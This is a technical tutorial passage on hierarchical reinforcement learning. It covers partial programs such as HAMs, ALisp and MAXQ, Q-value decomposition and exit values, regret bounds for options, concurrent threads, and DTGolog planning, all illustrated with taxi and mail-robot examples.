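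Dietterich accepts these risks because a subtask learned without regard to what comes afterwards can be reused anywhere, and the agent can ignore many details of the state while it learns. Andre and Russell later split the value function in a way that allows similar savings without giving up hierarchical optimality. Without discounting, the gap also disappears when a subtask can end in only one state, because the value of what follows is then the same however the agent completes the subtask. The taxi's `drive` routine, which always ends at its target, is an example.

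### What happens when a designer adds options

Adding options at choice points never lowers the value of the best completion, whatever the environment and reward function. Let P be a partial program, and let P⁺ be the same program with extra options at some choice points. Any completion of P can be extended to a completion of P⁺ that never selects a new option, by adding any rule for the choice points that only new options lead to. The agent never reaches those points, so it behaves the same way and earns the same reward in both programs. The best completion of P⁺ is therefore at least as good as the best completion of P.

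The least constraining machine, which Parr calls the null HAM, loops forever over a choice among all primitive actions, so its best completion is the optimal flat policy.

The proof does not apply to recursive optimality. Suppose the program in the two-door example at first offers only the far door. The recursively optimal policy then has a total cost of 7. If the designer adds the near door, the subroutine for leaving the room switches to it and the total cost rises to 12, while the hierarchical optimum stays at 7.

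The proof also does not cover how long learning takes. Dietterich remarks that offering options alongside primitive actions preserves the optimum but may hinder learning, and he cites 1998 experiments by Hauskrecht and colleagues. Each new option adds a table entry for every choice point where it appears, and may lead to joint states that the agent could not reach before. It also spreads exploration over more alternatives. In a task with ten choices in a row, where only one option is right each time and a mistake ends the episode without reward, an agent that picks at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes with two options per choice, and once in 59,049 with three. Until the first success, the agent has no evidence that any option is better than another.

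An extra option can also speed up learning if it is a shortcut to a useful state. The theorem guarantees only that the option will do no harm in the limit.

### How fast learning is

Parr and Russell's convergence theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes. Results about speed usually bound the regret, which is the total reward an agent loses over K episodes by following the policies it has learned so far instead of the best one. In *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023) attributed the advantage of options to the smaller number of decisions the agent makes. If an episode lasts L time steps and an option lasts τ steps on average, the agent makes d ≈ L/τ decisions per episode, and their bound on the regret depends on d.

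A year later, Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, proved a sharper bound. Their algorithm estimates a model of the SMDP and adds a bonus to the value of options it has rarely tried, so that uncertainty leads to exploration. Leaving out logarithmic factors, with S states, O options and A primitive actions, the two bounds are:

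- with fixed options: L √(S O K d)
- with primitive actions only: L √(S A K L)

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, there are four primitive actions, and the agent has two options that last 20 steps on average. Then d is 50, and the bound with options is √(2 × 50 / (4 × 1,000)), or about 16 percent, of the flat one. The agent would reach the same average loss per episode in one fortieth as many episodes. But the simple form of the bound holds only once K reaches L⁴S³Od, which is 10²⁰ episodes with 100 states. The result is more useful for explaining why options can help than for predicting the outcome of any experiment.

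The bound should carry over to partial programs, because a reduced program is itself an SMDP. S becomes the number of reachable choice points, O the number of options at each, and d the number of choices per episode. However, the algorithm assumes that every option lasts at least one time step, and the taxi program chooses a passenger and then a direction with no time step between them. The designer would have to combine the two choices into one or change the order in which the algorithm computes its values.

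The bound guarantees little benefit for the taxi program. `drive` reaches a choice point at nearly every step, so d is close to L, and O equals the number of directions. Any gain would have to come from the smaller set of options or from a reduction in the number of joint states, but joint states can even outnumber environment states. In this theory, the programs that benefit most run for a long time between choices.

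Regret also leaves out the loss caused by the restriction itself, because it compares the agent with the program's best completion. In the example with the doors, the best completion's return is 2 lower per episode than that of the side passage, so the learner loses 2 per episode relative to the flat optimum, however well it learns. If a flat learner's regret after K episodes were 1,000√K and the program's 160√K, the program would have the smaller total loss for the first 176,400 episodes and the larger one after that. No theorem bounds the loss from the restriction for programs in general. A program can even make the goal unreachable, as in the grid with inner walls, where no completion reaches it from the top row.

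Most partial programs also leave choices open inside their subroutines, so results for fixed options may not be enough. In the 2023 paper, the agent learns each option separately before combining them, and its regret grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K. At that rate, cutting the average loss per episode by a factor of ten takes 1,000 times as many episodes instead of 100 times as many. The 2024 algorithm alternates between learning the options and learning how to combine them, keeping one fixed while learning the other, and its regret grows as √K.

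That improvement depends on the strong assumption that the best way to carry out each option in isolation is also part of an optimal policy for the whole problem. The assumption fails in the two-door example, where the best way to leave the room is the wrong way to reach the goal. So the result applies to subroutines with a single exit, like `drive`, but not to partial programs in general. HAMQ-learning doesn't need this assumption, because it treats the choices at every level as one problem. The bound also contains two coefficients that grow when the current policies rarely visit the states that matter, and Drappo and colleagues leave open whether this dependence is unavoidable or comes from a weakness in their proof.

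### Beyond tables

The convergence theorem and these bounds assume a table with a separate entry for each state. In a large environment, a designer would instead use a neural network, which generalizes from one state to others. But updating the estimate for one choice point then changes the estimates for others, so the proof that errors shrink no longer works. Parr and Russell proposed using function approximation with HAMs but proved nothing about it, and they warned that even merging similar states can make reinforcement learning oscillate or diverge.

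Agnostic reinforcement learning avoids estimating values state by state. The agent must find a policy nearly as good as the best in a given class, which need not contain the flat optimum. When the class consists of a partial program's completions, this is the same goal as hierarchical optimality. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, start from the known negative result that, for some classes, the number of samples must grow with the smallest of A^L, the size of the class, and the number of state-action pairs. They then define the spanning capacity of a class as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single time step in any deterministic environment. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets this capacity as the size of the largest haystack in which an environment can hide a needle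 from that class.

If the agent can query a simulator for any state and action, a small spanning capacity is necessary and sufficient for efficient learning, up to factors that depend on the episode length and the logarithm of the class size. Jia and colleagues show that this condition is not sufficient if the agent can only run whole episodes, by constructing a class with a small spanning capacity that still takes more than polynomially many episodes to learn. They add a second condition under which learning is efficient again.

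A program with few choices is an easy case in this theory. If a program has at most d choices per episode, with m options at each, and its fixed parts are deterministic, it can produce at most mᵈ different runs in a deterministic environment. Its spanning capacity is therefore at most mᵈ, however many states there are. A simple way to learn, even in a random environment, is to run the program many times, picking options at random. To estimate the value of a completion, the agent averages the rewards from the runs in which all its picks agreed with that completion, scaled up to make up for the runs that didn't. The same runs can be used to evaluate every candidate. This is importance sampling, and the number of episodes it needs is roughly mᵈ times the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the square of the permitted error.

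With d = 3 choices of m = 4 options each, mᵈ is 64. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent then needs about 88,000 episodes, up to a constant factor, to find a completion within 0.1 of the best among a million candidates. If it instead chose freely among four actions for 20 steps, the 64 would become 4²⁰, or about a trillion. The candidates can be neural networks, since the argument doesn't rely on a table. But the number of episodes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If every possible completion of a program with n choice points is a candidate, that logarithm grows in proportion to n, and the advantage over a table is gone.

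## Splitting the value function along the program's subroutines

A HAMQ-learning agent has to relearn the same route for each subroutine that uses it. Andre and Russell addressed this by splitting each Q-value into parts according to when the agent collects the reward. Some parts depend on very little of the joint state, so the agent can learn them from every situation in which they have the same value.

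### Three parts of a Q-value

Suppose the agent selects option u at a choice point ω inside some subroutine. The ALisp decomposition is

Q(ω, u) = Qr(ω, u) + Qc(ω, u) + Qe(ω, u)

- Qr is the expected reward while u runs. The option may be a single move or a call that takes many steps.
- Qc is the expected reward after u ends and before the current subroutine returns.
- Qe, the exit value, is the expected reward after the current subroutine returns.

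Marthi and colleagues leave out discounting in their version, so a reward counts the same whenever it comes.

Suppose the taxi is at (2,2), driving to Ann at (1,2), who wants to go to (1,3). Moves never fail, each time step gives a reward of −1, and dropping Ann off adds 10 and ends the episode. After `drive` returns, the taxi still has to pick Ann up, move one square and drop her off, so Qe = −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7.

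| Direction | Qr | Qc | Qe | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| west | −1 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| north | −1 | −2 | 7 | 4 |
| east | −1 | −2 | 7 | 4 |
| south | −1 | −2 | 7 | 4 |

Qr is the same for every move. Qc depends only on the taxi's position and its target, so `drive` can use the same Qc values whether `fetch` or `deliver` called it. Qe depends on Ann's destination, her generosity and anything else that affects what the taxi earns later.

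MAXQ has counterparts of Qr and Qc but not of Qe. In Dietterich's example, a taxi is one step from its passenger, and the best policy from there is worth 10. The MAXQ hierarchy computes this as −1 for the move, 0 for what remains of Navigate, −1 for the pickup that completes Get, and 12 for the delivery that completes Root. Dietterich proves that this decomposition can represent the value of any policy that fits the hierarchy. MAXQ can still lose optimality because each subtask compares its options by Qr + Qc and any pseudo-reward, ignoring the terms that belong to the levels above it.

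This is why a subtask without exit values takes the near door in the two-door example. The taxi program has the same problem when `serve` selects a passenger. Qr covers the drive to the passenger and the pickup, Qc covers the delivery, and Qe covers everything after the dropoff. Suppose Bob's trip earns 7 but ends in a remote corner, while Ann's earns 6 and ends in the center, where the later fares are worth 3 more. Without Qe, the taxi picks Bob and earns 2 less in total.

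The drawback of keeping Qe is that it tends to depend on most of the state variables in a large world, because it sums all rewards after the current subroutine ends, while Qr and Qc sum only rewards from within it. In Marthi and colleagues' taxi world, new passengers replace the old ones after each dropoff, so Bob has no effect on Qe while the taxi is fetching Ann. If waiting passengers stayed until the taxi served them, ten passengers with four possible levels of generosity each would give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, without counting their locations and destinations.

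Andre and Russell's HORDQ algorithm learns the three parts. The updates follow from the definitions if a fixed step in the program counts as a choice with one option. Suppose the agent selects u at ω and then reaches another choice point ω′ in the same subroutine. Qr(ω, u) moves toward the reward collected on the way, Qc(ω, u) toward Qr + Qc at ω′, and Qe(ω, u) toward Qe at ω′. If the subroutine returns instead, Qc moves toward 0 and Qe toward the full Q-value at the next choice point in the caller.

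### Ignoring parts of the state safely

State abstraction is safe if the agent can ignore some variables without making worse decisions. Dietterich gives conditions that a designer can check from the environment and the hierarchy, without knowing any values. A set of variables is irrelevant to a subtask if no reward, pseudo-reward or termination test inside the subtask depends on them, and if they and the other variables change independently of each other while the subtask runs. The passenger's start and destination meet these conditions in Navigate, because they don't affect how the taxi moves or when it has arrived.

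Dietterich's taxi world has 500 states: 25 squares, 5 passenger locations (four stops and the taxi) and 4 destinations. Flat Q-learning needs a table of 3,000 entries. MAXQ without abstraction needs 14,000, so the split by itself makes the table larger. Navigate accounts for 8,000 of these, and removing the passenger's location and destination from its state reduces them to 400: 25 squares, 4 targets and 4 directions. The one-step rewards of the four moves take up another 2,000 entries, but they are always −1, so 4 entries are enough.

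Funnel actions, Dietterich's term for actions that lead from many starting states to few final ones, provide a different saving. Wherever the taxi starts, it is at the passenger's stop when Get ends. The value of the rest of the task therefore depends only on the passenger's start and destination, which have 16 combinations instead of 500 states. This works only without discounting. If the reward after Get is worth 7 and γ is 0.9, it is worth 6.3 to a taxi that needs one step and about 5.1 to one that needs three, so the value also depends on the starting square.

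Dietterich concluded that successful state abstraction requires defining subtasks by termination conditions, as in MAXQ, rather than by partial policies, as in HAMs. Andre and Russell (2002) gave a counterexample by obtaining significant state abstraction with partial programs in ALisp while keeping hierarchical optimality.

Each part of the Q-value can have its own abstraction, so two joint states can share an entry for Qc even if they differ in Qe. If all joint states that share an entry for a part have the same true value for that part, abstraction changes neither the sums nor the best option at any choice point. Dietterich's conditions carry over to Qr and Qc, provided that the subroutine's code does not test the ignored variables either. For Qe, the groups of joint states that can share an entry are often small, because so much of the state can affect later rewards.

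### Computing the exit value from the caller's values

Marthi and colleagues' solution in 2006 was to compute Qe instead of learning it. The reward after a subroutine returns is reward that its callers collect, and the callers' own Qr and Qc already describe it. Let Vr and Vc be the values of Qr and Qc for the option that the completion selects. At the choice of direction while the taxi is driving to Ann, the exit value is

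Qe(DIR, d) = E[ Vr(PICK) + Vc(PICK) + E[ Vr(DELIVER) + Vc(DELIVER) + E[ Vr(SERVE) + Vc(SERVE) ] ] ]

The names in capitals are the labels in the taxi program. The program continues at PICK in `fetch` when `drive` returns, at DELIVER in `serve` when `fetch` returns, and at SERVE in the main loop when `serve` returns. Each expectation E averages over the states in which that subroutine may return. The formula ends with the main loop because nothing comes after it. With the numbers above, the pickup contributes −1, the delivery contributes −1 − 1 + 10 = 8, and SERVE contributes 0 because the episode is over. The total is 7, as in the table.

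Marthi and colleagues prove the same formula for call stacks of any depth. Besides Qr and Qc, the agent needs only the exit distribution of each subroutine, Pe(ω′ | ω, u), the probability that the subroutine returns in joint state ω′ if the agent selects u at ω and then follows its completion.

Exit distributions often have a simple structure that the designer knows in advance, so the agent doesn't need another large table to represent them. `drive` always returns with the taxi at its target, and `fetch` always returns with the passenger on board. `serve` either ends the episode or leaves the taxi where it is and draws the new passengers independently of one another. The agent then has to estimate only the probability that the episode ends and the distribution of a single passenger's start, destination and generosity.

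If the designer doesn't know the exit distribution, the agent can learn it in much the same way as a Q-value. When the agent goes from ω to another choice point ω′ in the same subroutine, it moves its estimate for ω a small step toward its estimate for ω′. When the subroutine returns, the agent moves its estimate for ω toward a distribution that gives the exit state probability 1. Marthi and colleagues call the resulting algorithm HOCQ, for hierarchically optimal cascaded Q-learning.

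While the program runs, the interpreter keeps a stack of Q-functions alongside the call stack. At each call, it does the following:

1. It reads the value of every possible exit state from the caller's Q-function.
2. It averages these values with the exit distribution of the called subroutine, which gives Qe.
3. It adds Qr and Qc and puts the result on top of the stack, where it guides the choices inside the subroutine until the subroutine returns.

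A Q-function on this stack only has to be correct for the states that can occur during that call, which allows a compact representation.

In the two-door example, the caller's values for the two exits are −10 and −3. A MAXQ designer would have to guess these pseudo-rewards, but here they come from the caller's learned values and change as those values improve.

### Additive irrelevance

An agent doesn't need the whole Q-value to choose well. Suppose that

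Q(ω, u) = Q1(ω, u) + Q2(ω)

where Q2 does not depend on the option. For any two options u and v, the difference Q(ω, u) − Q(ω, v) equals Q1(ω, u) − Q1(ω, v), because Q2 cancels. The option with the highest Q1 is therefore also the one with the highest Q. Marthi and colleagues call this additive irrelevance.

The agent can leave out Qe when it chooses a direction in `drive`, because `drive` has only one possible exit state and Qe is therefore 7 in every row of the table. Marthi and colleagues credit this unique-exit condition to Andre's 2003 dissertation. The condition fails at the choice of passenger, because the passenger's destination determines where the taxi ends up. It also fails for `drive` if the taxi has a fuel gauge, because a detour then leaves less fuel at the exit.

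A weaker condition covers more cases. Suppose the state also describes the traffic in detail. The traffic changes at random each time the taxi serves a passenger, and the taxi pays a toll per passenger when it is heavy. The traffic affects the exit value of `serve`, so the unique-exit condition does not hold. But the choice of passenger does not affect the traffic. If the toll is 5 and the probability of heavy traffic on the next trip is 0.3, the expected toll is 1.5 whether the taxi takes Ann or Bob.

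Marthi and colleagues express this as the factored exit condition. They call a set of variables D decoupled from a subroutine if no choice inside the subroutine changes the distribution of D at the exit. The condition holds if the exit value is the sum of two terms:

V(ω′) = V1(R at the exit) + V2(D at the exit)

R is the set of variables V1 depends on. The expected value of V2 is the same for every option, so additive irrelevance applies and the agent needs only V1. In the traffic example, D is the traffic, R is the taxi's position and the new passengers, and V1 is the exit value without tolls. The agent no longer has to learn what the traffic will be after each trip. A variable can be in both R and D, in which case the agent needs one exit distribution for it instead of one per option.

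The designer must specify D and R for each subroutine and provide a procedure that removes V2 from the exit value. If the designer doesn't know enough about a subroutine to choose D and R, R can contain all the variables and D none, and the interpreter then computes the same values as before.

### Separators

The factored exit condition is of little use if the traffic changes at every time step instead of once per passenger. A longer trip then gives the traffic more time to change, so the choice of passenger affects the distribution of the traffic afterwards, but only through the length of the trip.

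A set of variables S is a separator for another set W if, given the values of S at exit, the distribution of W does not depend on the option. In this example, the time and the taxi's position are a separator for the traffic and the new passengers. This lets the agent split the calculation in two. The caller's side computes the expected exit value for each possible exit time and position, averaged over traffic and passengers. Inside `serve`, the agent needs only the probability of each exit time and position under each option to average these values.

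Suppose Ann's trip takes 3 steps and earns 6 after time costs, while Bob's takes 8 steps and earns 7. Both end in the same square, and the next fare has a toll of 5 if traffic is heavy when the current trip ends. The probability of heavy traffic is 0.1 after 3 steps and 0.4 after 8. The expected tolls are 0.5 and 2, so Ann's trip is worth 5.5 and Bob's 5, before adding the later rewards common to both.

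This division also speeds up learning, because the agent can apply each piece of experience to more situations. It can learn how traffic develops from every trip, whoever the passenger is. When and where a trip ends depends only on the taxi's location and the passenger's start and destination, at least if moves never fail and the taxi takes the shortest route.

In the variant with cliffs, the traffic again changes only once per passenger, but a trip through the mountains is riskier than one across the plains because a failed move can take the taxi over a cliff. The agent can't split off any part of the exit value, because a fall ends the episode and eliminates all later rewards. Suppose a trip across the plains earns 5, and a trip through the mountains earns 8 but has a 10 percent chance of a fall, which gives a reward of −10 instead. If the later rewards are worth F, the plains are worth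 5 + F and the mountains 0.9 × (8 + F) − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2 + 0.9F. The mountains are better only if F is below 12, so the choice depends on rewards unrelated to either passenger. A separator still helps. It consists of the taxi's position and a yes-or-no variable for whether the taxi has fallen.

The method fails when cliffs are combined with traffic that changes at every step. Suppose the taxi is a few squares from a fork, where it can take a slow, safe road or a fast one through the mountains. The slow road is better if traffic stays light, but if traffic builds up before the taxi reaches the fork, the fast road may be worth the risk because it gives the taxi a better chance of avoiding the toll. Traffic never slows the taxi down, but the arrival time still depends on the current traffic because it affects which road the agent will choose.

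Marthi and colleagues found no way to handle such cases exactly with a compact exit distribution. Ignoring the traffic would systematically underestimate the exit value, because it assumes that the agent will also ignore the traffic at the fork. The traffic influences the exit distribution only through the agent's later choices, so the distribution is a mixture over the ways those choices could develop. Marthi and colleagues suggest that a few of these, such as "in no hurry now, but in a hurry at the fork", may be enough for an approximation. They give no bound on the resulting error, and they expect larger applications to need approximate versions of the factored exit and separator conditions as well.

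### Several threads at once

A player in a strategy game controls many peasants at once. An ordinary ALisp program has one program counter, so a designer would have to interleave all of the peasants' tasks in one piece of code. In *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Marthi, Russell and colleagues (2005) argue that a multithreaded partial program is the best way to express what designers know about such problems. Their language, concurrent ALisp, allows a program to have several threads, each with its own program counter and call stack. Each peasant can have a thread that runs the same gathering routine, and the joint state then includes the states of the environment and all the threads.

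The threads have to be synchronized, and *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Keepaway* (Bai, Russell and Chen, 2017) gives a rule for doing this with several copies of a HAM. If any machine reaches a choice state, the others wait. If several machines are at choice states, the agent makes one joint choice. The copies then behave like a single machine, and HAMQ-learning can find its optimal completion as before.

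The number of joint choices grows exponentially with the number of peasants. If ten peasants have five options each, a single decision has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. According to the 2005 paper, its algorithms can still learn and act efficiently. This must depend on some structure in the Q-function, since an arbitrary function could have its maximum at any of the combinations.

Suppose the Q-function is a sum of terms that each involve only a few threads. In the simplest case, the peasants stand in a row and each term depends on the choices of two neighbors. For each of the second peasant's five options, the agent finds the best option for the first, which takes 25 evaluations. It can then drop the first peasant and continue with the second and third. Nine such rounds take 225 evaluations and find the best joint choice exactly. If every term involved all ten peasants, there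 would be no saving.

One way to obtain such a sum is to split the reward among the threads. In Russell and Zimdars's *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, each subagent has its own reward function and learns its own Q-function. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and selects the action with the largest sum. If the separate rewards add up to the total reward, their expected totals under any fixed policy add up too, so the split itself introduces no error.

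The learning rule can still introduce an error. In Q-learning, a subagent's update assumes that the next action will be the best one for that subagent, but the arbitrator may select a different one. Suppose two peasants can go to a site with a single tool. Whoever gets the tool earns 10 and the other earns 0, but if they share it they earn 6 each. Working elsewhere would earn them 15 in total. With local Q-learning, each subagent values the site at 10, so the arbitrator adds these to get 20 and sends them there, where they earn 12. Russell and Zimdars avoid this with Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning that updates toward the value of the action the agent takes next. Each subagent then learns that the site is worth 6 to it, so the arbitrator compares 12 with 15 and sends them elsewhere. They report that Sarsa subagents reach a globally optimal policy, while local Q-learning does not.

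The same arithmetic applies when the subagents are threads of a partial program. Russell and Zimdars add that in some cases each Q-function needs only a much smaller set of states and actions. For example, a miner's estimates might leave out the woodcutters unless they get in the miner's way.

### Choices with no action in between

When the taxi selects Ann and then a direction, it makes two decisions without taking a step. Bai and Russell, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions*, call the passage from one such choice point to the next an internal transition. The call stack changes, the environment does not, and the reward is 0. If the agent makes choice c in environment state s with stack z, and the next stack is z′, then

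Q(s, z, c) = max_c′ Q(s, z′, c′)

The value of selecting Ann equals the value of the best direction the agent can choose next. HAMQ-learning still keeps a separate estimate for selecting Ann and moves it gradually toward that value. With a step size of 1/8, the agent has to select Ann 18 times in the same joint state to close 90 percent of the gap, even if its estimates for the directions are already right.

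Bai and Russell's algorithm, HAMQ-INT, applies the equation directly. It keeps a clock that advances only when the agent acts in the environment. If the clock has not advanced between two successive choice points, the transition between them was internal, and the algorithm stores it as a rule. It then computes the Q-value of that choice from the values of the options at the next choice point. If those options also lead to internal transitions, it continues until it reaches choices that involve an action. The algorithm needs to learn values only for these choices.

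Storing a rule for each environment state would take a lot of memory, but the program usually tests only a few conditions between one choice and the next. In Bai and Russell's example, a robot selects a speed, slow or fast, and then repeatedly selects a direction until it arrives. Between choices, the program tests only whether the robot is already at its destination. The algorithm stores the outcome of this test with each rule, so two rules, one for each speed, cover every square except the destination. This also keeps the set of rules small when the environment is continuous.

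The rules are valid because the program always does the same thing between two choices if its tests have the same outcomes. Bai and Russell define their machines this way, while Parr and Russell's original definition also allowed random transitions between machine states. HAMQ-INT also removes a difficulty with the convergence theorem for HAMQ-learning, which requires time to pass, on average, between choice points. Once the algorithm has found all the internal transitions, it only has to learn values for choices that are followed by at least one time step.

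Concurrent programs have even more internal transitions. In Keepaway, a part of simulated soccer, three keepers try to hold on to the ball against two opponents. Suppose the joint choice is that the keeper with the ball passes, another keeper moves and the third stays put. The program then reaches a choice of receiver for the pass and direction for the move, and after that a choice of speed for each, all before anyone acts. With two possible receivers, four directions and two speeds each for the pass and the move, the value of the original joint choice is the largest of 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 learned values. HAMQ-INT has fewer values to learn, but it must search a tree like this one whenever it evaluates such a choice.

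## How DTGolog fills open choices by planning

DTGolog, the decision-theoretic version of Golog, fills in a program's open choices before the agent acts. Its interpreter searches the program's possible executions in a model of the environment. The designer writes this model as axioms in the situation calculus, a logical language McCarthy introduced in 1963 for reasoning about actions.

### Situations, fluents and axioms

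A situation is a history, the sequence of actions that have occurred so far. The constant S0 is the initial situation, in which nothing has happened yet, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from taking action a in situation s. If a mail robot starts in S0 and drives to Ray's office and then to Craig's, the resulting situation is do(go(Craig), do(go(Ray), S0)), with the earliest action innermost. Different histories are different situations, even if they leave the world in the same condition.

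A fluent is a property that can change from one situation to the next, such as the robot's location, robotLoc(s). The designer writes a precondition axiom for each action, which states when the action is possible, and a successor-state axiom for each fluent, which states how its value depends on the latest action and the situation before it. Ferrein and Lakemeyer (2008), in *Logic-based Robot Control in Highly Dynamic Domains*, use a robot that travels between offices. In slightly different notation, its axioms are:

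Poss(goto(r), s) ≡ robotLoc(s) ≠ r

robotLoc(do(a, s)) = y ≡ a = goto(y) ∨ (a is not a goto action ∧ robotLoc(s) = y)

So the robot can travel to any office except the one it is in. It is in office y if it has just traveled there, or if it was already there and has just done something other than travel. Without the last part of the axiom, the designer would have to state separately that handing over mail doesn't move the robot, that ringing a bell doesn't, and so on. With 20 actions and 50 fluents, there are 1,000 such pairs to consider, but only 50 successor-state axioms to write. The difficulty of specifying everything that actions leave unchanged is known as the frame problem, and axioms in this form are Reiter's solution to it.

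The axioms also make it possible to answer questions about later situations. Suppose the robot travels to office 6215 and then hands over some mail. Handing over mail is not a goto action, so the robot's location is the same as in do(goto(6215), S0), which is 6215 by the same axiom. This procedure, called regression, works backward through the history until the question depends only on facts about S0, which the designer has listed.

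### Golog programs

Golog builds programs out of the actions that the axioms describe. Its main constructs are:

| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| δ₁ ; δ₂ | execute δ₁, then δ₂ |
| φ? | continue only if φ is true in the current situation |
| δ₁ \| δ₂ | execute either δ₁ or δ₂ |
| (π x) δ(x) | pick a value for x and execute δ with it |
| if, while, procedures | as in other languages, including recursion |

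The two nondeterministic constructs, δ₁ | δ₂ and (π x) δ(x), are Golog's choice points. A test can restrict earlier choices. For example, the program (π r) (goto(r) ; mailWaiting?) succeeds only if the robot goes to a room where mail is waiting. The designer doesn't have to write how to find such a room.

The relation Do(δ, s, s′) defines what a program means. It holds if the program δ can end in situation s′ when it starts in s. Each construct translates into ordinary logic:

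Do(δ₁ ; δ₂, s, s′) ≡ ∃s″ ( Do(δ₁, s, s″) ∧ Do(δ₂, s″, s′) )

Do(δ₁ | δ₂, s, s′) ≡ Do(δ₁, s, s′) ∨ Do(δ₂, s, s′)

To run a program δ, the Golog interpreter proves that Do(δ, S0, s) holds for some s. The proof is constructive, so it yields a particular s, which can be any successful history. Since s is a history, it gives the agent a list of actions to execute.

### Nature's choices, sensing and rewards

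Successor-state axioms require every action to have a definite effect, but a robot that sets off for an office may not get there. Boutilier and colleagues solve this by associating each stochastic action with a finite set of deterministic ones, from which "nature" picks one at random. In their example, when the robot completes a trip with the action endGo, nature picks endGoS with probability 0.9 and the robot arrives. Otherwise nature picks endGoF and the robot ends up in the hall. The probabilities can depend on the situation. Only nature's actions appear in the successor-state axioms, so those axioms have the same form as in Golog.

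An MDP assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, but a robot has to check. For each of nature's actions, the designer therefore writes a sense condition, a formula that is true exactly when nature picked that action. The sense condition for endGoS is that the robot is in the intended office, and the one for endGoF is that the robot is in the hall. The interpreter adds a sensing action after each stochastic action it puts into a policy.

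Rewards are a function of the situation. Since a situation contains the whole history, a reward can depend on the latest action, or on when it occurred, without a separate state variable to record this. The designer also sets a horizon, the largest number of actions that the interpreter looks ahead. DTGolog's construct pickBest(x, F, δ) picks the value of x from the set F that is best for the program δ. F has to be finite because the interpreter evaluates every member.

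### How BestDo evaluates a program

DTGolog replaces Do with BestDo(δ, s, h, pol, val, pr). Given the program δ, the current situation s and the number of actions h left before the horizon, the interpreter computes the best policy pol, its expected total reward val, and the probability pr that the program executes successfully. The rules depend on how the program begins, and in each rule E stands for the rest of the program.

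- If the program is empty or h is 0, nothing more happens. The value is reward(s) and the success probability is 1.
- If the program begins with a deterministic action a that is possible, BestDo evaluates E in do(a, s) with horizon h − 1. It adds reward(s) to the value and puts a at the front of the policy. If a is impossible, the policy is Stop, the value is reward(s), and the success probability is 0.
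- If the program begins with a stochastic action, BestDo evaluates E once for each outcome that nature can pick. The value and the success probability are the averages over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The policy is the action, a sensing action, and then a conditional with one branch per outcome.
- If the program begins with a test φ?, BestDo goes on to E if φ is true. If φ is false, the result is the same as for an impossible action.
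- If the program begins with a choice δ₁ | δ₂, BestDo evaluates δ₁ ; E and δ₂ ; E and keeps the better one.

The remaining constructs reduce to these. For example, "if φ then δ₁ else δ₂" is shorthand for (φ? ; δ₁) | (¬φ? ; δ₂), and pickBest is a choice among copies of δ, one for each value of x.

In the rule for choices, E follows both alternatives, so the value of each includes everything that happens afterwards. DTGolog therefore does not need the exit values that ALisp needs for hierarchical optimality. If no execution can fail and the horizon is long enough, the policy is the best completion of the program from the starting situation. However, the interpreter evaluates E again for every alternative.

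The published rule for stochastic actions omits reward(s), so a reward earned by one stochastic action is left out of the total if another stochastic action follows immediately. The Prolog implementation, *An Offline Decision Theoretic Golog Interpreter* (1999), adds reward(s) in this rule as well, so its total includes all the rewards.

### Two deliveries by hand

The following program is a simplified version of the one that Boutilier and colleagues wrote for their mail robot:

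```
while (some p has mail and attempted(p) is false) do
   pickBest(p, {Ray, Craig},
      (p has mail and attempted(p) is false)? ;
      go(p) ; give(p))
```

In this example, go is deterministic and give is stochastic, because the recipient may be out. Either way, attempted becomes true for that person, so the robot tries each person once. The first delivery is at minute 10 and the second at minute 30. A delivery to Ray at minute t is worth 30 − t, and he is in with probability p. A delivery to Craig is worth 20 − t/2, and he is in with probability 0.9. Nothing else earns a reward, and the horizon is 4 actions.

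Suppose p is 0.8. If the robot picks Ray, BestDo proceeds as follows:

1. The test is true and go(Ray) is possible. It earns nothing, and 3 actions remain.
2. For give(Ray), BestDo considers two outcomes. With probability 0.8, Ray is in and the reward is 30 − 10 = 20. With probability 0.2, he is out and the reward is 0.
3. After either outcome, the loop continues because Craig has not had his turn. The option of picking Ray again fails the test and has success probability 0, so BestDo picks Craig.
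4. Craig's delivery is worth 20 − 15 = 5 at minute 30, and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average.
5. The total is 20 + 4.5 = 24.5 if Ray is in and 4.5 if he is out. The average is 0.8 × 24.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 20.5.

If the robot picks Craig first, his delivery is worth 15 at minute 10, or 13.5 on average. Ray's is worth 30 − 30 = 0 at minute 30, so the average total is 13.5.

| First delivery | p = 0.8 | p = 0.3 |
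|---|---|---|
| Ray | 20.5 | 10.5 |
| Craig | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The same program sends the robot to Ray first when p = 0.8 and to Craig first when p = 0.3. Boutilier and colleagues saw the same reversal with their mail robot when they lowered the probability that its high-priority recipient was in. A programmer could write the rule by hand, since Ray should come first when 20p + 4.5 > 13.5, or p > 0.45. But that threshold depends on the travel times and rewards, and with more recipients there are more orders to compare.

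### Programs that can fail

The success probability is the total probability of the branches in which the program reaches its end or the horizon without encountering an impossible action or a false test. Boutilier and colleagues interpret it loosely as the degree to which the interpreter followed the program.

If DTGolog compared options only by expected reward, the agent could prefer to abandon the program. Suppose every action has a reward of −1, and the agent can either finish the program in five more actions or take an option that leads straight to a false test, where the program fails. Finishing is worth −5 and failing is worth 0. DTGolog therefore never chooses an option with success probability 0 over one with a higher probability. In all other cases, it chooses the option with the higher value.

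This rule excludes an option only if it is certain to fail. An option worth 10 that succeeds 1 percent of the time beats an option worth 9 that succeeds 99 percent of the time. A designer who wants the program followed more closely would have to use a stricter comparison. The horizon can also keep the search from detecting a failure, because an execution cut off by the horizon counts as a success. If an action is bound to fail at the fifth step, a search with horizon 4 gives a success probability of 1.

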